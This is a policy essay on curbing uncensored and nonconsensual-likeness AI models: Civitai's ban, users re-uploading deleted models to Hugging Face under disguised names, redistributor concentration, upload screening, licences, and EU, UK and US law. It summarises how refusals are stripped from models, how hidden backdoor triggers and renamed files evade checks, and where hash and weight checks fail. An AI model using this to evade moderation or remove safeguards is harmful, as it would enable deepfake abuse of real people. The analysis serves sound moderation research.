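In May 2025, Civitai extended its ban on sexual images of real people to all likenesses of real people. The earlier rule depended on how people used a model, which the site could not see after they downloaded it. A moderator can apply the new rule by reading the name on the model's page, without guessing the uploader's intent. However, the rule also removes harmless models, including ones for satire.

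According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai made the change under pressure from payment processors, which did not want to be associated with such material. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, a press release they updated on 27 May, welcomed the ban and expected it to remove all 35,000 models in their study. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich later found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000. Their total is higher, probably because they identified models later and by a different method.

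### What happened to the deleted models

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before the deletions, but users had begun organising when the site first hinted at a change. They gathered on Discord, a chat service, downloaded models of real people and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Some shared a program that moved files in batches. Hundreds of members were still moving models when 404 Media looked at the group.

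The copies on Hugging Face had names like "Test model", with no mention of the person they imitated. To find one, a user went to a separate website that the group had built and entered the model's old name, old address or hash (a fingerprint calculated from the model's file). The website showed sample images and linked to the copies. 404 Media's reporter entered details from Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models and found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face.

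That is about a tenth of the deleted models. The search covered only one group's archive on one hub, so the share still publicly available is probably higher, and private copies can't be counted. Volunteers presumably saved the most popular models first, in which case the archived tenth could account for much more than a tenth of the demand.

The ban still made these models harder to find. Anyone browsing Civitai could previously come across them, along with pictures of what they did, but after the ban a person had to know about the group or its website. That must have put off some casual users. Researchers could estimate how many by comparing downloads of the re-uploaded models with the same models' earlier figures on Civitai. A drop from 400 downloads a year to 20, for example, would mean the ban had worked quite well even though the file survived. 404 Media's article gives no download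 counts for the copies.

Hidden names also make it harder for the people in the pictures to find and report the models. A woman could once have searched Civitai for her own name and complained about what she found, but the same search on Hugging Face would show nothing to her or to anyone else who might have reported the model. Moderation that relies on complaints therefore works worst on files whose uploaders have hidden what they are. Hugging Face could find such files itself by comparing the fingerprints of its files with those on the list of deleted models. This would take few resources and produce almost no false alarms, but it would miss any file that had been changed even trivially, because the change gives the file a new fingerprint.

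Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, from 2025, reports dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, with file names that made their purpose clear. The models clearly broke Hugging Face's content policy, and the company removed some of them after the press coverage.

In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that many others were still there. One user had more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude pictures of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. The file names included the pornographic image model each adapter worked with, and none of the adapters had an age check. Most of the accounts Transformer had identified a year earlier still existed, though some or all of their content had gone.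 These examples don't show how many of the 5,000 copies from Civitai survived, but they show that a year of bad publicity had not led Hugging Face to search effectively for such files, even those with revealing names.

### How far Civitai's ban applies to language models

A likeness model has few substitutes, because someone who wants pictures of one particular woman can't use a model of another. Deleting it stops them from making those pictures unless a copy survives or they train a new model, which Hawkins and colleagues report can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a home computer. Uncensored language models are much more alike. If Hugging Face deleted nine out of ten, most users would switch to one of the rest and hardly notice. A ban like Civitai's would therefore probably do less to reduce what people can do with language models, even if it removed the same share of files.

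Complete language models are far larger than image adapters, so a group of volunteers would find it harder to move 50,000 of them in a few weeks. But they would need to move far fewer, and redistributors already routinely copy popular models.

### Acting against redistributors

10a Labs argues that the supply of uncensored models is most concentrated at the stage where accounts make compressed copies. More than a thousand accounts remove safeguards, but three accounts made 4,205 of the 8,164 compressed copies it found on Hugging Face, or 52%. Closing three accounts is much easier than closing a thousand. The benefit of closing further accounts falls quickly, because the fourth and fifth largest redistributors made only 345 copies between them and the rest average fewer than four each.

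Hugging Face could remove at most 52% of the existing copies by closing the accounts of the three largest redistributors. Availability would almost certainly fall by less, because many of the copies duplicate one another. For example, Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored model that other accounts have since copied 73 times. If the three redistributors also made 52% of those copies, deleting theirs would leave 35, and a user needs only one.

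If Hugging Face closed the accounts, less popular models could lose every compressed copy, but the originals would remain under their makers' accounts, and anyone with a suitable computer could compress them again. Other redistributors would probably take over some of the work, since the people who now send requests to the largest account would still want copies. Copies on Ollama and other sites are outside Hugging Face's control. The closures might affect new models more than old ones, because for some weeks after a release there may be only one or two compressed copies, and a delay would matter to people who can't make their own.

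One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. The researchers describe this as a takedown that failed to reduce supply, and write that the account's models persist as copies elsewhere. They don't say how many persist, or whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. Searching for another compressed copy of each of the 936 models could fill these gaps at least in part, and would give the first direct measurement of the effect of closing a redistributor's account.

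Closing accounts would also remove many ordinary models. The smallest of the three redistributors has 364 uncensored copies among more than 26,000 models, so deleting the account would remove about 70 other models for each uncensored one. Hugging Face could avoid this by deleting only the uncensored copies, or by asking redistributors to stop converting models that carry certain labels. Producers might then drop the labels, which would make their models harder for ordinary users to find but also harder for moderators and researchers to count.

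### Screening uploads

The security company Protect AI scans models uploaded to Hugging Face for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download, according to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. These scans protect users from being attacked by a file they download, but they do not test what the model will write.

The hub would have to send harmful requests to each model to find the uncensored ones. Lin and colleagues ruled this out for the whole site because installing each model takes too long, but checking only new uploads would be easier. Hugging Face grew by about 530,000 model repositories between January and August 2026, or roughly 2,500 a day. If each model took ten minutes to install, fewer than 20 machines running around the clock could install them all. The hub would actually need several times more, since the test itself takes time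 and the largest models need many chips each, but a company valued at almost $13 billion could plausibly afford it.

Deciding what counts as a failure would be harder. To check a sample of their results, Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to each of 106 models and counted the answers that contained no stock refusal phrase. The uncensored models answered 69% on average and the ordinary ones 23%. That gap is wide enough to sort most models, but an ordinary model with weak safety training could score higher than an uncensored one that still declines some subjects. A model's score also depends on the questions asked, since the uncensored models answered 89% of the requests about malware but only 40% of those about adult content.

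This kind of test would miss a hidden trigger, such as the secret phrase that Qi and colleagues trained into GPT-3.5 Turbo. Asking more questions would not help much, because the number of possible phrases is practically unlimited.

Inspecting the weights might help a hub detect models whose refusals have been removed. An adapter file contains only the changes its maker made, and for a complete model the hub could find the changes by subtracting the base model's weights. It could then check whether they suppress the base model's refusal direction. But this check could miss refusals removed by fine-tuning, and the hub may not know which weights to subtract if the uploader doesn't name the base model. A model with a hidden trigger could also pass, since its ordinary refusals may be intact. Every fine-tune changes the weights, so finding a change wouldn't tell the hub what it was for.

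Testing models for political leanings may be easier than deciding which leanings to allow. A hub could run a political questionnaire on every upload, but it would then have to decide which scores were acceptable, and any decision would involve the hub in the political dispute.

Screening might be more useful for labelling models than for banning them. Hugging Face could publish each model's compliance rate on its page, next to the malware scan result. A drawback is that people who want an uncensored model would find one more easily. But the label would not depend on the uploader's honesty, and it would warn people about ordinary fine-tunes that had accidentally lost their refusals, which no keyword search can find.

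## What licences and laws have achieved

Besides Hugging Face, the developer of the base model and governments could also act against an altered model. The developer may have released the base model under a licence that forbids harmful uses, and governments can ban some kinds of model or decide who is legally responsible for them. Neither licences nor laws have had much visible effect on uncensored language models. The licences are hard to enforce and often get lost when people copy a model, and most of the relevant laws concern sexual images rather than refusals.

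### Permissive and use-restricted licences

A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, lets people use, change and share a model for almost any purpose. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that anyone who passes the model on must include the full licence text, a copyright notice and credit to earlier authors. These conditions do not limit what people do with the model, so someone who removes the refusals from a model under Apache 2.0 and keeps the notices does not breach the licence.

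A use-restricted licence includes a list of banned uses. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes several such licences. The OpenRAIL family, which covers some of the Stable Diffusion image models, bans uses such as giving medical advice and spreading false information to harm others. Meta's Llama models have their own licence, whose acceptable use policy bans violence, terrorism, harassment and impersonation, among other things. Google's Gemma models also come with terms of use.

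These lists don't match what the models refuse to do. Several developers' terms restrict professional advice, but Henderson and Lemley report that the models gave medical, legal and financial advice when asked. A person can therefore break the licence with an unaltered model, while someone who writes a crime novel with an uncensored one can still comply. Meta narrowed this gap in September 2024 by adding a ban on removing safety measures to its policy for Llama 3.2.

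Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that of the licences on 605,367 models, 62.8% were permissive and 19.0% were machine-learning licences, the category for licences that restrict use. However, Longpre and colleagues found that models with unrestricted licences have lost some of their share of downloads, mainly to models with acceptable use policies.

### What enforcement requires

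Suppose a producer removes the refusals from a Llama model, a redistributor compresses it, and a third person downloads the compressed copy to write scam messages. Meta's policy could stop the scammer only if he had notice of the terms, the terms applied to his copy, and Meta could find him and was willing to sue.

American courts generally hold people to online terms if a site gave them reasonable notice, according to Henderson and Lemley. Meta's official download page gives that notice by making users accept the licence. But many other pages share copies without asking users to accept it, and the scammer probably used one of those. If so, he has no contract with Meta, and a contract binds only the people who made it.

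Open-source software licences use copyright to bind people who never signed anything. Anyone who copies the work needs the owner's permission, and the owner can make that permission depend on keeping to certain terms. Henderson and Lemley argue that this method probably fails for AI models because weights are probably not copyrightable.

American copyright protects the work of human authors, but a training program sets a model's weights, and nobody chooses the individual numbers. The law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights arguably fall under that exclusion because they determine how a computer turns an input into an output. A developer can't easily claim the weights as a database of its training text either, because it seldom owns the text. It may own the software that comes with the model, but users can run the weights with other software.

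Courts do protect compiled programs, which are also long strings of numbers that no person wrote directly, but Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because a compiler translates code written by a programmer, and weights have no such original. This seems right, but it is a prediction about how courts would rule, since no test case had reached one when they wrote. They analyse American law, though they cite scholars who see similar problems in Canada and the EU.

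Meta would have a better case against the producer, who may well have accepted its licence. He could still argue that federal copyright law overrides the licence, because Meta is using it to control copying of something Congress left unprotected. Courts disagree about this argument. In 1996 one federal appeals court upheld a contract that banned commercial use of a database. In 2022 another rejected a claim by Genius, a song-lyrics site, that Google had broken its terms by copying lyrics to which Genius did not own the rights. Henderson and Lemley think that bans on harmful uses, the terms that matter most for uncensored models, would survive more often than bans on competing with the developer, because a rule against impersonation, for instance, protects something other than control over copying.

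The producer of a modified model is fairly easy to find, especially if the uploader follows the Llama 3.1 licence, which requires the names of derived models to begin with "Llama". A scammer who uses the model is much harder to find because he runs it on his own computer, where Meta can't see what he does.

The last requirement is an owner willing to act. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, despite clear evidence of misuse. Their closest example is from March 2023, when Meta began sending copyright takedown requests to people hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model. Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested the requests. The requests targeted copies of Meta's own model, not versions with refusals removed.

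The one later sign of activity comes from Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that the company sends takedown requests to websites, services and businesses that misuse its models, and escalates them if necessary. It names no case, so outsiders can't tell whether any request concerned an altered model or whether the requests worked.

Some of the developers that have been reluctant to enforce their terms in court are among the richest companies in the world, so cost alone doesn't explain their reluctance. Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers also hold back because many of them trained their models on text from websites whose terms forbid copying. A company that asks a court to enforce its own terms strictly may have to explain why it ignored those websites' terms. If it loses, the ruling could weaken other developers' terms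 as well as its own.

Developers also use their terms to keep out competitors and to intimidate researchers who look for flaws, so Henderson and Lemley see some benefit in those terms being weak. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban those directly.

### Licences as grounds for removal

A licence can be useful without a court ruling on whether weights are copyrightable, because a hub is free to remove a model that breaches it. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) include licensing among the practices the industry has developed in response to demands for moderation, and call these practices important but limited. Hugging Face cited software terms when it removed a singing model of Xi Jinping, though it didn't apply those terms consistently.

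The argument also works only where the licence contains a relevant rule. If Hugging Face removed every uncensored Llama for breaching Meta's policy, producers could switch to base models under Apache 2.0, which has no such rule. Switching would be easy, because the same methods remove refusals from most model families. Removing models for licence breaches might still be worthwhile if the base model were much better than anything available under a permissive licence.

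### Whether the terms survive copying

A licence can't give anybody notice, or give a hub a reason to act, if it is lost when the model is passed on. Henderson and Lemley say that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or left out. Laufer and colleagues found the same tendency when they compared models on Hugging Face with the models they came from. Licences drifted from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones, the latter requiring derived works to stay under the same terms. They call this counter-intuitive, because a derived model would normally inherit its parent's restrictions. This is the most direct evidence on altered models, although it covers derivatives of every kind.

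Jewitt and colleagues examined whether software complies with the licences of the models it uses. They searched GitHub for Python code that used any of 9,112 Hugging Face models with more than 20 likes, and compared each program's licence with the model's. By their rules, 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and a program (35.5%) broke the model's terms. In 85% of these violations, the model had a machine-learning licence and the program a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the programs that used models with machine-learning licences had such a licence themselves.

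More users may be aware of the restrictions than the 0.4% suggests. The researchers found the programs by searching their code for model names, and such programs often contain no weights but download them from Hugging Face when they run. If a program downloads them from Meta's own page, the user still has to accept Meta's licence there. The restrictions are more likely to disappear when the program downloads someone else's copy.

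The violation rate also depends on how one reads the licences. Jewitt and colleagues wrote their own rules for machine-learning licences, which usually require a program to include the model's terms even if its code is under another licence. When they used the European Commission's compatibility table, which has no rules for these licences, the rate fell from 35.5% to 3.2%. Their reading seems closer to what the licences require. But the study is better evidence that programmers ignore model licences when they choose licences for their own programs than that users never see the model licences.

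Model publishers and programmers often fail to meet even the light conditions of permissive licences. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models labelled with permissive licences. The full licence text was missing from 95.8% of them, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the programs that used models with complete notices, only 5.75% kept those notices. Programmers are more careful with their own work, since 74.2% of the GitHub programs in the audit had a proper licence text and notice. A label such as "apache-2.0" on a model's page still tells most people what they need to know, so the practical loss is smaller than these figures suggest.

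The researchers warn that if the licence text is missing, ordinary copyright may apply and leave users without permission to copy the model. That applies only if the weights are copyrightable. If Henderson and Lemley are right that they are not, users lose little when a permissive licence is missing, and a use-restricted licence does little to restrain people who never agreed to it.

None of these studies looked at uncensored models separately. The data from *Uncensored AI in the Wild* could be a starting point, because Sokhansanj collected the licence that each repository declared, if any. Checking how many of the 4,386 Llama repositories in that data still name Meta's licence would take very little work.

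### Llama's licence compared with Qwen's

If use restrictions deter people from removing safeguards, uncensored versions of Llama and Gemma should be rarer than their popularity would suggest. The count by 10a Labs allows a rough check. Despite its restrictions, Llama accounts for 52% of the uncensored repositories that the company traced to a known Western base model. Multiplying each family's share of the Western or Chinese models by that group's share of the total gives approximate figures for the whole collection, which runs from January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs did not record licences, but Alibaba and Mistral released most of their open-weight models in those years under Apache 2.0 and some under narrower terms.

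| Base model family | Usual licence in this period | Approximate share of uncensored repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | use-restricted | 30% |
| Gemma (Google) | use-restricted | 10% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | 30% |
| Mistral | Apache 2.0 | 9% |

Meta's and Google's model families, which carry use restrictions, together supply about 39% of uncensored versions, and the two mostly permissive families supply about the same share. The restrictions haven't stopped people from making many uncensored versions.

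This doesn't show that the restrictions had no effect. People mostly alter models they already know, and Llama was very popular, so without its licence there might have been twice as many uncensored versions, or the same number. The growth of Qwen could reflect people avoiding Meta's terms, or just as easily Qwen's wider popularity.

A fairer comparison would use the share of each family's derivatives that are uncensored. For Qwen, that is roughly 3,700 of the 113,000 derivatives that Hugging Face counted in early 2026, or about 3%. Calculating Llama's share would require a count of its derivatives that uses the same definition. Even then, the two families might attract different users. Two image models from the same developer would allow a closer comparison. Black Forest Labs released a version of FLUX.2 with 9 billion weights under a non-commercial licence and one with 4 billion under Apache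 2.0. Researchers could count the adapters for fake nude pictures made for each, although the smaller model might attract more adapters because it is easier to run.

### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider too, as a rule of thumb, if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

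Almost no adapter comes close to the one-third threshold. For a given model, the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, pretrained their filtered models on 550 billion tokens, a third of which is about 183 billion, and attacked them with further training on 300 million. That attack used far more training than removing refusals requires, yet it would have had to be about 600 times larger to reach the threshold. Removing the refusal direction involves no further training.

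The people who make and share uncensored models therefore have no duties as providers under this test. The original developer keeps its own duties but has no control over the altered copies. The threshold is a reasonable way to identify modifiers who have in effect built a new model, but it is poor at catching dangerous changes because removing safeguards takes little compute. A much lower threshold would catch more of them but would also burden many hobbyists whose adapters only change a model's writing style. Even a modifier who did become a provider would mainly have to document the change, unless the model was among the few that the Act treats as a systemic risk.

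### Sexual deepfakes and abuse images

The law is stricter about sexual images. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also bars providers from putting a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against producing this material, such as abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

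A website that undresses people in photographs falls plainly within the ban. But the ban applies to AI systems, and a shared adapter can't produce a picture until someone loads it with a base model, so it is debatable whether the person who uploads the adapter, or the hub that hosts it, has placed a system on the market. The Commission may settle this in its guidelines. A draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

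The ban is only days old, so it is too early to judge its enforcement, but tests from June 2026 provide a baseline for measuring its effect. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, studied Hugging Face's Spaces, which let visitors run a model in their browser. They gave nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and asked for a topless version, which seven of the models produced.

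The researchers also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and always returned an error message. Of 1,081 different requests in a week, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those asked the model to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. Some people probably reworded their request after the error and tried again, so the share of users making sexual requests may have been lower. Repeating both tests in 2027 would show whether the models and the demand had changed, but not whether the ban was the cause.

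British and American laws have concentrated on the people who make or share the images. When Transformer reported on celebrity deepfake models in 2025, Britain was about to make creating sexual deepfakes illegal but had not explicitly banned distributing the tools. The offence of creating an intimate image of an adult without consent came into force in February 2026. But the British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to produce child abuse images. Such a law would allow prosecutors to act against someone for uploading such an adapter without having to prove that it had ever produced an image.

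In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement doesn't extend to models, so a victim can use it to remove a fake picture but not the adapter that made it.

Public officials have also used older laws. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued, under California's law against unfair business practices, the operators of websites that had adapted open image models to undress people in photos. Henderson and Lemley point out that the developers of such models had not sued, although their licences banned this use. Private companies may have had more effect than laws or licences, since Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors.

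### American policy on open-weight models

American federal policy has mostly not restricted open-weight models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, considered options that included government approval of a model's licence before its release, but recommended monitoring the risks instead of restricting the weights. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged developers to release open-weight models. Neither document imposes duties on people who remove safeguards or on the hubs that host the results.

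California has tried to regulate AI through licences. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large developers to put hidden labels in AI-generated content and to make their licensees keep the labelling feature. A developer that learns that a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The law itself then requires the licensee to stop using the system, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the licence alone. But someone who downloaded a third-hand copy may never have had a licence.
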